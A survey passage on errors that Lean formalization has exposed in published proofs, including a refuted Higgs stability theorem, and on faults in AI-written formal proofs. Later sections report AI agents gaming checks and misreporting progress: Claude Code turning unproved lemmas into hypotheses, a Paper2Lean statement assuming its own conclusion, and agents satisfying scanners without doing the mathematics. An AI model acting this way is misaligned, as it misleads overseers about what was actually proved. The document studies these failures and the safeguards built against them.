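| Textbook counterexamples | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 224 | 302 |
| Steps in AI reasoning | 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 234 | 295 |
| Automatic formalizations | 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 249 | 313 |

The other models include GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are far behind the best systems of late 2026. The comparison is evidence that the training helped, but it is weak evidence of how well AI can find counterexamples now.

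The proof-writing model often uses a different example from the one proposed. This distorts the training, because the model that proposed the example gets credit for a bad guess. It does no harm when someone only wants to test whether an assumption is needed, since any verified counterexample shows that it is.

### When an assumption only looks used

Deleting a hypothesis can break a proof even when the theorem is true without it. Suppose someone proves that n ≤ n·n for every positive whole number n by citing Lean's lemma `Nat.le_mul_of_pos_left`, which states that m ≤ n·m if n is positive. Applying the lemma requires a proof that n is positive, so the hypothesis counts as used. The lemma would be false without it, since n = 0 and m = 1 would give 1 ≤ 0. But the theorem only needs the case where m equals n, which also holds at n = 0 because 0 ≤ 0. Another lemma, `Nat.le_mul_self`, gives the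 result for every natural number.

Sometimes a library lemma makes a stronger assumption than necessary, such as a field where a commutative ring would be enough. Every theorem that cites the lemma then has to assume a field as well. A tool that checks only the later theorem will find that its proof does use the field assumption, so it's better to start with the most basic lemmas.

Automation can also make a hypothesis look necessary when it isn't. Lean's `simp_all` simplifies with every available hypothesis, and Isabelle's `sledgehammer` searches a large collection of facts for any that finish the step. In the coding theorem, b > 0 follows from squareness and also from b being a power of two. If the search returns squareness, that hypothesis looks necessary even though the other fact would have worked. The retrospective by Bayer and colleagues fits this pattern. So when deleting a hypothesis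 breaks a step, it makes sense to rerun the automation on that step before concluding that the hypothesis is needed.

A search like the one by Li and colleagues would also have failed on the squareness assumption, because no number b satisfies the other assumptions and violates this one. A simple precaution is to first try to prove the dropped hypothesis from the remaining ones, since a proof would show that there is no counterexample to find.

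## A stability theorem in particle physics that formalization refuted

A condition in a widely cited 2006 paper on Higgs fields is too weak, which makes the paper's main stability theorem false. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) describes how he found the error by accident while trying to add some standard results to Physlib, a Lean library for physics. He chose the 2006 paper because it was the usual reference and because he expected it to be easy to formalize and probably correct.

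### The potential and the published condition

The Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass. In the Standard Model of particle physics, its value at each point is a *doublet*, a pair of complex numbers. The two-Higgs-doublet model is a popular extension with two doublets, Φ₁ and Φ₂. Its potential V(Φ₁, Φ₂) is the part of the energy that depends only on the values of the fields. The potential is *stable* if it is bounded below, meaning that a single number c satisfies V ≥ c for all Φ₁ and Φ₂. Without such a bound, the model would have no state of lowest energy.

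The general potential has 14 real parameters. Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, made it manageable by using the model's symmetry. V depends on the two doublets only through four real numbers:

- K₀ = |Φ₁|² + |Φ₂|²
- K₁ = 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂)
- K₂ = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂)
- K₃ = |Φ₁|² − |Φ₂|²

Here Φ₁†Φ₂ is the complex inner product. K₀ measures the overall size of the fields. Dividing the other three numbers by K₀ gives a vector k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) of length at most 1, and every such k occurs for some pair of doublets. The potential becomes

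V = K₀·J₂(k) + K₀²·J₄(k),

where J₂ comes from the quadratic terms of the potential and J₄ from the quartic terms.

If we fix k and increase K₀, we move outwards along a ray, and V is a quadratic function of K₀. It is bounded below on that ray exactly when J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0. Maniatis and colleagues required this for every k of length at most 1. Tooby-Smith calls this requirement condition C. Maniatis and colleagues stated that it is necessary and sufficient for the potential to be at least "marginally" stable, because it is equivalent to V ≥ 0 for K₀ → ∞ in every direction k. Their Theorem 1 reduces condition C to a test at no more than ten computed values.

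### The step that would not go through

Tooby-Smith formalized the argument up to this point and found it correct, including the four numbers, the range of k and the formula for V. Lean also accepted a proof that every stable potential satisfies condition C. The argument fails in trying to prove the converse, that every potential satisfying condition C is stable.

In Lean, the definition of stability has the form `∃ c, ∀ H, c ≤ V H`, where H stands for a pair of doublets. Anyone who wants to prove it has to supply one c that works for all pairs. Condition C supplies only a separate bound for each k. When J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest point on the ray is at K₀ = −J₂/(2J₄), where

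V = −J₂²/(4J₄).

This is finite for every k, but nothing in condition C stops it from getting lower and lower as k changes.

Cauchy's proof had the same fault in the order of its quantifiers. The phrase "for n large enough" made it hard to see, as "for K₀ → ∞" does here.

### A potential that meets the condition and has no lower bound

A different choice of quantifiers doesn't yet show that the theorem is false, so Tooby-Smith built a counterexample. He set m₁₁² = m₂₂² = 0, m₁₂² = i, λ₁ to λ₅ equal to 2, and λ₆ = λ₇ = −2 in the usual notation for the parameters. The potential is then

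V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + |Φ₁ − Φ₂|⁴,

with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)².

Condition C holds. J₄ is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be 0, so J₂ = 0 as well.

To see that V has no lower bound, take Φ₁ = (a, 0) and Φ₂ = (a·e^(−iθ), 0), with a > 0 and a small positive angle θ. This gives

V = −2a² sin θ + 4a⁴(1 − cos θ)².

For a fixed θ, the best choice of a brings V down to −¼·cot²(θ/2), which tends to minus infinity as θ shrinks to zero.

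| θ | J₂ | J₄ | K₀ at the lowest point | Lowest V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 10° | −0.174 | 0.00023 | 376 | −32.7 |
| 1° | −0.0175 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 376,000 | −3,283 |
| 0° | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

V is bounded below on every ray in the table, and it is constant at θ = 0. The problem arises on rays close to θ = 0, where J₂² shrinks like θ² but J₄ shrinks like θ⁴, so J₂²/J₄ grows without limit.

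A numerical check could easily miss this. Scanning θ in steps of one degree would give a minimum of about −3,283, so the potential would seem stable. Steps of a tenth of a degree would give about −328,000. The minimum keeps falling as the grid gets finer, which is the warning sign.

Tooby-Smith uses a different family of fields with the same limiting behaviour, and Lean has checked that the potential is unstable and satisfies condition C. (His prose version of the fields has two slips. The imaginary part in Φ₂ should be negative, and the parameter t should be the arctangent of 1/(2√(|c|+1)) rather than of 2√(|c|+1). With both corrections V comes out as −(|c|+1), as he states.)

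He didn't formalize Theorem 1 itself, since it only reworks condition C, but the theorem is easy to apply to this potential by hand. Its test uses the stationary values of J₄, which are 4 at k = (−1, 0, 0) and 0 at k = (1, 0, 0). Where J₄ is 0, the result depends on the sign of J₂. J₂ is also 0 there, so the theorem classifies the potential as marginally stable.

One could rescue Theorem 1 by defining marginal stability as condition C. But a "marginally stable" potential might then be unbounded below, and Maniatis and colleagues write that a stable potential must be bounded below.

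### The corrected condition

Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that the potential is stable if and only if there is a number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k of length at most 1,

J₄(k) ≥ 0, and if J₂(k) < 0 then J₂(k)² ≤ 4c·J₄(k).

This follows from the formula for the lowest point on a ray, because no ray may dip below −c. The missing condition was therefore a single limit on how far any ray can dip. In the counterexample, c would have to be at least ¼·cot²(θ/2) for every θ, which is impossible because that expression is unbounded.

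The new condition is again the conclusion rearranged, as with Markov's inequality, but the rearrangement is useful because it eliminates K₀. An easier condition to check is that J₂ is strictly positive wherever J₄ is zero. Maniatis and colleagues call this stability "in a weak sense", and it guarantees a lower bound. J₂ is also positive near the zeros of J₄, so the potential doesn't dip along those rays. On the rest of the ball, J₄ stays above some positive number, which limits how far the potential can dip.

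However, this strict version is stronger than necessary. If we remove the quadratic terms from the counterexample, V becomes |Φ₁ − Φ₂|⁴, which is never negative, even though J₂ is zero wherever J₄ is zero.

Condition C would have been more convenient than the corrected condition because it doesn't require finding a c. Tooby-Smith considers it an open question whether the corrected condition can be simplified further. In principle it can be reduced to a test on the 14 parameters alone, because Alfred Tarski proved that any statement made from polynomial inequalities and quantifiers over the real numbers is equivalent to one without quantifiers. But the general method for removing quantifiers can produce enormous formulas, and nobody has found a short one for this problem.

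### What the error affects

Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later results. Many authors consider only the quartic terms when they test stability, so J₂ is zero everywhere and condition C correctly reduces to J₄ ≥ 0. When the quadratic terms are included, the error matters only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, where J₄ and J₂ are both zero for some k.

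The two worked examples in the 2006 paper support this assessment. They are a model by Gunion and colleagues and the minimal supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model. The stability test uses J₄ > 0 everywhere in one and the strict "weak" condition in the other, and both conditions are sound. Tooby-Smith also doesn't believe that the paper's results on symmetry breaking and particle masses are affected in any major way, though he hasn't formalized them.

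Adding any δ > 0 to J₄ in the counterexample, however small, also makes the potential stable. Its lowest value is then about −1/(4√δ), which is −250 for δ = 10⁻⁶. So a stable potential close to the boundary may have a very deep minimum, which a yes-or-no stability test doesn't reveal.

### Three verdicts

When a proof assistant rejects a published argument, the investigation can end in three ways. The theorem may be false, because some example meets all its stated assumptions but violates its conclusion. The proof may be incomplete, with a step that doesn't follow, though the theorem may still be true. Or the theorem's statement may omit a condition that the proof uses, and stating it makes both correct.

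A theorem that omits a needed condition is also false as stated, but its existing proof already establishes the corrected version, so the repair takes one line. The error in the Higgs theorem is more serious. Its argument establishes only that V is bounded on each ray, and its claim to characterize stability completely is wrong. Tooby-Smith needed a different condition and a new proof.

### A boundedness condition lost in retelling

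People can also drop a theorem's conditions when they cite it from another field. Yang, in *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*, looked at models of how the brain works out which past actions earned a reward. Many of these models use *actor-critic* learning, in which one part estimates how good a situation is and another adjusts behaviour accordingly. Neuroscientists cite a theorem that this kind of learning converges. Yang reports that the theorem as usually retold is false because it omits a boundedness assumption, without which learning can diverge.

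A much simpler update rule shows how boundedness can matter:

x_{t+1} = x_t − x_t³/t.

Each step pushes x towards zero, and the step size shrinks over time. If the values stay bounded, they converge to zero, as they do from x₁ = 0.5. But from x₁ = 3 the next values are −24, 6,888 and about −10¹¹, because the push grows so fast with x that each step overshoots by more than the one before. A proof that assumes the values stay bounded is correct, but its conclusion doesn't hold for every starting point.

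Yang's system, Kairos, tests scientific claims with formal proofs, randomized tests and a simulation of neurons. With the assumption restored, Lean accepted 12 theorems with complete proofs. It also accepted two that rely on stated axioms about this type of algorithm, which are proved in a companion library. Three other theorems are deliberate counterexamples to the usual version. The error is in the retelling, which omitted the assumption.

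### A true theorem with a faulty textbook proof

A *decision stump* is a simple classifier that labels a number 1 if it is at most a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose t is unknown, and a learner is given n random examples with their correct labels and uses the largest example labelled 1 as its own threshold. The theorem is that for *any* distribution of examples, the learner's error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 29 examples are enough.

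In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019) formalized this theorem in Lean. (Their printed version allows one example fewer, but with 28 examples the chance of failure can reach 5.2%.) They compared their proof with those in three standard textbooks, which treat the two-dimensional version with rectangles. Two of the textbooks choose a number θ such that an example falls between θ and t with probability exactly ε. If at least one training example lands in that interval, the learner can make mistakes only inside it, so its error rate is at most ε. The probability that all n examples miss the interval is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

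There may be no θ for which the interval from θ to t has probability exactly ε. Let every example be 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and let t = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. An interval that ends at t has probability 1/2 if it contains 0 and probability 0 otherwise, so none has probability 0.25. The proof depends on the unstated assumption that the distribution is continuous.

The theorem doesn't need that assumption. The repaired proof uses the largest θ for which the interval from θ to t, endpoints included, has probability *at least* ε. The probability that all n examples fall outside this interval is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If one falls inside, the learner's mistakes all lie in the part of the interval strictly above θ, which has probability at most ε. In the example, θ is 0, and the learner makes no mistakes once it has seen a 0.

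The textbooks also skip *measurability*. The probability that the error rate is at most ε is defined only if the training samples with this property form a set to which the theory assigns a probability. Tassarotti and colleagues proved this separately from the main argument. They stress that the faults, which leave the textbook proof incomplete, can be repaired, and that all three textbooks later derive the result correctly from general theorems.

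### A false lemma under a theorem that remains open

*A sharp version of Talagrand's selector process conjecture* (Pham, 2024) is about families of sets. A *cover* of a family is a collection of sets such that every member of the family contains at least one of them. Each covering set with m elements adds pᵐ to the cover's total, where p is between 0 and 1, and the family is *p-small* if some cover has a total of at most 1/2. A fractional cover may also give sets partial weights. One of Pham's theorems turns a fractional cover with a small total, made of sets with at most t elements, into an ordinary cover whose total is small when p is reduced by a factor of roughly log t.

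In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) ran Theo, a system of AI agents that translates papers into Lean, on the conference version of this work. The agents couldn't prove Lemma 2.6. The published proof shrinks a chain of sets and assumes that the smaller chain still meets the original requirements. This requires an inclusion that the lemma doesn't state and that is false in general.

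The counterexample uses 13 elements, numbered 0 to 12. The family consists of the set {0, 1, 2} and the ten single-element sets {3} to {12}, with p = 1/16. A cover includes either the empty set, which has weight 1, or all ten single-element sets, which have a total weight of 10/16 = 0.625. Both weights exceed 1/2, so the family meets the requirement in Pham's argument that it not be p-small. A separate computer enumeration confirmed that the lemma fails for this family.

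Pham's proof uses the lemma in a counting argument for Lemma 2.9, an inequality that both main theorems depend on. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found no other proof of the inequality, so the system entered it as an axiom and proved everything else. The resulting Lean files contain no unfinished proofs, but a reader who lists the axioms will find the inequality, whose proof is the main difficulty.

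The lemma is false and the proof of the theorems is incomplete, but Soltani Moakhar and colleagues say the theorems may well be true. The work involved a computer scientist with limited knowledge of Lean, and the AI usage would have cost $688 at list prices.

A false intermediate claim did less damage in quantum theory. *Formalizing CHSH Rigidity in Lean 4* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) formalizes a theorem about a test in which two separated players score at most 2√2, or about 2.83. Any strategy that comes close to this maximum must essentially use one standard quantum state and the standard measurements. A published proof includes the claim that two operators constructed from one player's measurements B₀ and B₁ anticommute, meaning that reversing their order changes the sign of the product. This claim is false when B₀ = B₁.

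Zhao and Yu point out that their counterexample scores at most 2, so requiring a score close enough to the maximum excludes it. The claim would still be false, because one can add a dimension in which B₀ = B₁ and which the players' shared state never occupies. B₀ and B₁ then fail to anticommute even at the maximum score. This failure is harmless because it doesn't affect the shared state, but a repaired proof would have to claim only that the operators anticommute when applied to that state. Zhao and Yu's Lean proof avoids the problem with a different construction, so the theorem still holds.

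### How often formalization finds each kind of fault

Nobody has measured this on a representative sample of papers, though Theo's seven papers come closest. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found no false main theorem, one incomplete proof (Pham's) and one omitted condition. The omission was in a paper on the best location for a facility. Its bounds round cn down and fail if cn isn't a whole number. The paper also gave only a plot as evidence for its claim that a certain function never decreases.

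Seven papers are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the method could not have found every fault. The team formalized only selected main theorems and left out algorithms. It also accepted results from earlier papers as axioms, so errors in those papers would have gone unnoticed.

Omitted conditions seem to be common and mostly harmless. *Formalization of Harder-Narasimhan Theory* (Yuan, 2025) reports three examples from one algebra paper, including a lemma that fails for a space containing only zero. The paper's authors have since corrected them. In a discussion with Paulson and others on the Isabelle mailing list about errors found by proof assistants, Manuel Eberl wrote that formalizing any non-trivial proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases, a claim he thought was at most slightly exaggerated.

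Eberl added that most such faults are easy to fix and that people rarely publish them. Published cases therefore overrepresent false theorems and serious gaps. In his experience, the original authors answer a polite email only about half the time, even when it concerns a more serious fault.

Tooby-Smith chose this paper because it was likely to be correct, and it was one of the first physics papers anyone tried to formalize. He argues that if even this paper contains an error, many others probably do too. The way he chose it does make the result more worrying, but it is a single case, and a formalization that found nothing wrong would have attracted much less attention. He believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a research-level physics paper. That depends on what counts as trivial, since he cites an earlier formalization that found minor imprecisions.

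Errors that affect many later results are also more likely to be found in other ways, because somebody's calculation eventually goes wrong. Errors that survive for twenty years tend to be in cases that few people use, such as potentials exactly on the boundary of stability. So the small effect of the Higgs error is only weak evidence that errors in physics papers are usually harmless.

Finally, a verdict can change. "Incomplete" often means only that nobody has yet found a repair or a counterexample. Pham's theorems could still be proved or refuted, and the conjecture about natural latents has already gone from incomplete to proved.

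## An AI-written formal proof that gained assumptions: the Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equilibrium

The Higgs theorem was false because its condition was too weak. AI agents that write formal proofs often make the opposite mistake of assuming too much. An agent that can't prove a step can add it to the theorem's assumptions, and Lean will accept a weaker theorem than the one the author wanted.

Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, describes a project in which an AI-written formal proof repeatedly gained extra assumptions. Google's Gemini DeepThink first found a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Over ten days in March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code then turned it into about 10,400 lines of Lean, with help on individual lemmas from Aristotle, an automated prover. Ilin supervised for about 50 hours, paid $200 for a subscription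 and wrote no code. All 229 prompts are public, so readers can see how the extra assumptions were added and later removed.

### The theorem

A plasma is a gas of charged particles. Let f(x, v) be the density of particles at position x with velocity v, and let E and B be the electric and magnetic fields. Space is a *torus*, a box in which a particle that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. In a steady state nothing changes over time, and the Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations become

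1. v·∇ₓf + (E + v × B)·∇ᵥf = ν·Q(f, f)
2. ∇ × B = ∫ v f dv
3. ∇·E = ∫ f dv − ρ_ion
4. ∇·B = 0.

The left side of equation 1 describes how particles move and how the fields deflect them. Q describes collisions, and ν is their strength. Equation 2 is Ampère's law, which relates the magnetic field to the electric current. Equation 3 is Gauss's law, in which ρ_ion is a fixed background of opposite charge.

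The theorem is that every positive steady state that is smooth enough and meets two growth conditions has the form

f = ρ_ion/(2πT)^(3/2) · exp(−|v|²/2T), with E = 0 and B constant,

for some temperature T > 0. This f is called a *Maxwellian*, and it is the bell curve of velocities in a gas at rest. The proof combines classical steps:

- Collisions never lower entropy, and in a steady state they can't raise it either. This forces log f to have the form a(x) + b(x)·v + c(x)|v|².
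- Substituting this into equation 1 gives a polynomial in v that must be zero everywhere. Its cubic terms make c constant, and its quadratic terms make b constant on a torus.
- The curl of a field averages to zero over a torus, so Ampère's law rules out a net current, and b = 0. Gauss's law then gives E = 0 and a uniform density. B now has neither curl nor divergence, so it is constant.

### How lemmas became assumptions

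Suppose an agent has to prove that n < 2ⁿ and gets stuck. It can get past the problem in two ways:

```lean
theorem with_gap (n : ℕ) : n < 2 ^ n := by
  sorry

theorem with_assumption (h : ∀ k : ℕ, k < 2 ^ k) (n : ℕ) :
    n < 2 ^ n := h n
```

In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean prints a warning about the first theorem, and the command that lists axioms exposes the gap. The second theorem compiles without a warning, although it assumes exactly what it was supposed to prove. The list of axioms doesn't reveal this, because `h` is a hypothesis, not an axiom. A linter doesn't flag `h` either, because the proof uses it.

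When a lemma was difficult, Claude Code tended to add it to the main theorem as a hypothesis. Ilin calls this *hypothesis creep* and considers it the agent's most persistent failure. By 4 March the theorem had 42 hypotheses, most of which should have been lemmas.

The damage depends on the added assumption. If it follows from the original assumptions, the theorem covers the same plasmas as before, but nobody has proved the original version. If it holds only for some plasmas, the theorem covers fewer cases, and if no plasma satisfies it, the theorem covers none.

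On 2 March Ilin complained that the agent kept "adding hypotheses that are actually lemmas to be proven", and he had to repeat the point a day later. His complaints led to a rule in the agent's standing instructions that an unproved fact must be stated as a lemma with `sorry`, never as a hypothesis. This makes the project look less finished, but it adds no assumptions to the theorem. From 7 March, Claude Code also had to review the project as a hostile referee, and it found false and unnecessary assumptions.

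The number of hypotheses fell from 42 to 12 in the final theorem, but this overstates some of the progress along the way. At one stage, a single hypothesis replaced 15 conditions on how f behaves at high speeds. The new hypothesis was itself a bundle of conditions, so the list became shorter but the assumptions were no weaker. On 7 March, a general version of the theorem had no placeholders left, but it still assumed this bundle.

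The real reduction came when the agents proved that the physical collision operator satisfies all 17 conditions then in the bundle. The number of placeholders rose from 0 to 35 and returned to 0 the next day, after about 4,000 lines of estimates. Similarly, the general version assumed 22 properties of space, which a separate file proved for the torus.

Aristotle helped with the opposite problem, lemmas that assumed too little. Of 220 submissions, it proved 111 and disproved 28. Some of the false lemmas lacked a condition such as measurability, and others gave a decay rate that is wrong for the electrical forces in a plasma. If the agent had made one of these false lemmas a hypothesis, the main theorem would not have applied to any case.

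### Are the remaining twelve needed?

The 12 hypotheses are the four equations, ν > 0, ρ_ion > 0, f > 0, three smoothness conditions, rapid decay of f at high speeds, and a limit on how steeply f varies with velocity:

|∂f/∂vᵢ| ≤ C·(1 + |v|)^K · f.

Ilin notes that this limit doesn't follow from the decay condition. Faraday's law (∇ × E = 0 in a steady state) is not on the list because the proof derives it from the other equations.

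Ilin describes all 12 assumptions as physically meaningful, but that doesn't make them all necessary. Simple counter-models settle whether four of them are. The fields in these models are zero unless the table specifies them.

| Dropped hypothesis | Counter-model |
|---|---|
| ν > 0 | With ν = 0, an equal mixture of two Maxwellians with different temperatures |
| Ampère's law | A Maxwellian that drifts at a constant velocity |
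| Gauss's law | A Maxwellian whose density n(x) varies, held in place by E = T∇n/n |
| ∇·B = 0 | A Maxwellian with B = (sin 2πx₁, 0, 0) |

The first of these, ν > 0, can be weakened to ν ≠ 0. The proof uses it only to conclude that collisions produce no entropy, which also follows from ν ≠ 0. However, a negative ν has no physical meaning, so the weaker assumption adds no physical cases.

Like the perfect-square condition in the Diophantine theorem, the hypothesis ρ_ion > 0 follows from the others. The divergence of a smooth field averages to zero over a torus, so by Gauss's law ρ_ion equals the average of ∫ f dv, which is positive because f is. The redundant hypothesis does no harm, but no round of pruning removed it.

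### Checking that the assumptions can hold together

Here is a three-line example in Lean of a vacuous theorem, one whose assumptions nothing satisfies:

```lean
theorem vacuous (n : ℕ)
    (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) :
    n = n + 1 := by omega
```

Lean's `omega` procedure for whole-number arithmetic finds that the two assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. One object that meets all the assumptions is enough to show that they are consistent. Here no such n exists. If `h₂` were `1 < n`, then n = 2 would meet both assumptions, and Lean would reject the proof because 2 is not equal to 3.

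A contradiction among 42 conditions on f, E and B might be less obvious than one between two short inequalities. Reviewers including Gouëzel, a maintainer of Mathlib, suggested proving that the final 12 hypotheses can all hold at once. Ilin added a theorem showing that they can, using the Maxwellian with E = 0 and B = 0 as the example.

This is easy to check by hand. The density doesn't vary in space, the average velocity is zero, collisions leave a Maxwellian unchanged, and the total density is ρ_ion, so all four equations hold. Since ∂f/∂vᵢ = −(vᵢ/T)·f, the limit on steepness holds with C = 1/T and K = 1. Any other constant B also works, because the magnetic force is perpendicular to v. So every state the theorem allows does occur, and the theorem's conclusion can't be made sharper.

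The check detects only contradictions among the hypotheses. If the agent had added "f is a Maxwellian" as a thirteenth hypothesis, the same example would still satisfy them all, even though the theorem would be worthless.

The check also could not have caught the one error that reviewers found in the statement. Ilin wanted f to be infinitely differentiable, but Claude Code used the symbol `⊤`, which in Mathlib means *analytic*, a stronger condition. (An analytic function equals its power series near every point.) A Maxwellian is analytic, so it passes the check under either condition. Gouëzel noticed the error after the project was announced, in the only line he had checked. The corrected version requires only three derivatives in velocity and two in space.

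The stronger requirement excluded no steady states, because by the corrected theorem every steady state that meets the weaker conditions is a Maxwellian with constant fields, which is analytic. But the original version did not establish this, and anyone applying it would first have had to prove that f was analytic.

### How common such faults are

Researchers measure AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. Its automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically certified issues, such as counterexamples, vacuous theorems and unsound axioms. The remaining 92% or so have no such certificate, so they are not proven errors. The audit also found faults of meaning, such as missing hypotheses and simplified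 problems, which are harder to certify by machine.

These faults distort scores in both directions, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues showed on corrected subsets. A prover gets credit for a vacuous problem without doing any mathematics. If a problem lacks a needed assumption, its statement may be false, in which case no valid proof exists.

The best figures for research papers come from *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their AI system translated 20 papers on optimization into Lean, and every project compiled without placeholders. Human experts then compared 494 items with the papers and judged 473 of them faithful. The other 21 were only about 4% of the items, but they were spread over seven of the 20 papers.

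One of them came from a remark that the solution of a certain equation converges in a strong sense if a function has the "Kadec–Klee property". The Lean version had this property as both its hypothesis and its conclusion, so its entire proof was `id`, the function that returns its input. The claim about the solution was missing, but the system's own check of meaning still passed the statement.

*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026) gives an example from algebra. GPT-5.6-Sol spent eight days formalizing almost the whole paper in Lean and finished on 7 August. Two days later, Enomoto's project checked the code against the manuscript and found that two branches of the main theorem relied on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Further work had removed these hypotheses by 10 August. The same formalization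 had exposed gaps in two of the paper's original arguments that several AI reviews had missed, so formalizing a proof can reveal some gaps while hiding others in added hypotheses.

### Rules against invented assumptions

The number of placeholders left in such a project can be a misleading measure of its progress. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes work on part of a landmark result about what a referee can verify by questioning two parties who share quantum entanglement. On 29 April, only the main theorem still contained the placeholder `sorry`, but 114 of the 283 statements the project was tracking were not fully formalized, because their statements, proofs or dependencies were still unsettled. One lemma assumed the existence of the measurement it was supposed to construct. Elsewhere, an agent had defined one side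 of an equation to be the other side, which made the equation true by definition.

Lu and colleagues responded with several rules:

- A Lean theorem that represents a result in the paper must have the paper's statement, even if this brings back a `sorry`.
- A version with extra assumptions may stay as a helper lemma, but the missing step becomes a recorded task.
- One scanner flags names typical of unproved intermediate assumptions, and another flags hypotheses that repeat the conclusion.
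- Agents can't change the instructions for reviewing their own work.

Restoring the paper's statements raised the number of placeholders from one to ten, and the agents closed the last one on 23 May. Lu and colleagues later ran the final version of the first scanner on older versions of the code. It flagged 63 declarations in the version from 6 May and none in versions from 11 May onward. The absence of flags is weaker evidence than it appears, because a scanner finds only patterns that somebody has already noticed. Lu and colleagues report that the agents kept finding new ways to satisfy the checks without completing the mathematics. One of the original paper's authors therefore audited the final statements, and the team checked the definitions behind them.

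Banning all new assumptions would also be wrong, because sometimes the paper itself omits one it needs. The published theorem required a sampling parameter k ≥ md, but a later step needs k ≥ 400md. Agents recorded such discrepancies in 25 "gap notes", and human supervisors decided whether to correct the paper or the Lean code.

### Recovering an assumption or adding one

Bai and colleagues judge a new assumption by whether the source paper supports it. They accept one that the paper relies on but doesn't list, and reject one that only makes the proof easier.

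Their example of an acceptable addition comes from a theorem that an iterative method converges to a solution. The agents assumed that a solution exists and that the steps x_k − x_{k−1} shrink to zero. The published proof starts by choosing a solution and later uses the shrinking steps "by hypothesis", although the theorem states neither assumption.

This test shows which assumptions the proof uses, but not whether the theorem could hold without them. A counterexample shows that the theorem does need a solution to exist. Ordinary gradient descent, a special case of the method, satisfies all the other assumptions when applied to log(1 + eˣ), but this function has no minimum, so x drifts towards minus infinity in ever smaller steps. Bai and colleagues leave open whether the condition that the steps shrink follows from the other assumptions.

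Their example of an unacceptable addition comes from a theorem about motion with friction, which concludes that the speed falls faster than 1/t. The Lean version assumed that the velocity tends to zero, which is a weaker form of the conclusion. It also assumed several properties of an auxiliary function that the published proof constructs. A human reviewer removed these assumptions and proved those facts from the original assumptions.

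The source is a less reliable guide when its author has overlooked a condition. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that leaves such decisions to the paper's author and lists every added condition in a report. Its developers tried it on their own paper about treatment effects in extreme events and found that five of the seven results didn't hold as printed.

One claimed result was a formula for the average effect of a treatment when an unobserved shock W is very large. The paper assumed that, among people with the same observed characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how well someone would do with or without it. The proof needed this to hold among people with the same observed characteristics and the same shock.

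In the counterexample, a fair coin decides who gets treatment. Without treatment, the outcome is always 0. With treatment, the outcome is W for the treated group and would be T(W) for the others, where T(W) has the same distribution as W but is small whenever W is large. The two groups look identical overall but differ in extreme events. The formula relies on the treated group and gives 3/2. The true average over everyone is half that, 3/4, because the untreated group contributes nothing in the limit. The developers accepted the stronger assumption, and Lean now confirms the revised result.

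### Publishing the differences

Other projects leave the differences in place but tell readers about them. Applied Modeling Lib, a collection of AI-written formalizations in economics and related fields, attaches "formalization gap" notes to papers whose Lean versions have substantial extra assumptions, simplifications or missing conclusions. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), which describes the project under its earlier name, explains that each paper has one short file containing only its definitions and theorem statements. A person can check the translation by reading this file, while Lean checks the proofs.

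The library also publishes how many statements a person has compared with the paper. For Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on stable marriages, the count is 0 out of 6. AI systems also compare the statements, but the library rightly doesn't count this as human review, because the automatic check in Paper2Lean accepted the `id` proof. A gap note is therefore only as reliable as the comparison behind it, and a paper may lack a note because nobody has examined it.

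The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and then whether the code compiles. As an example, it misstates Fermat's Last Theorem by letting a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Although a false statement like this can't be proved, a statement that is too weak can be.

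Both questions can be hard to answer in practice. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, in around 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 13 million lines of Lean. Xena's author needed to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to compile it.

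Sometimes the statement itself is too long to read comfortably. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such group is on a certain list, and the definitions behind the Lean version take up about 5,600 lines. Xena considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that these definitions are right. A proof is good evidence that no wrong definition has removed a real group from the list, because removing one would make the theorem false. But it wouldn't reveal errors that make the theorem easier to prove, such as an extra entry on the list or too narrow a definition of "finite simple group".

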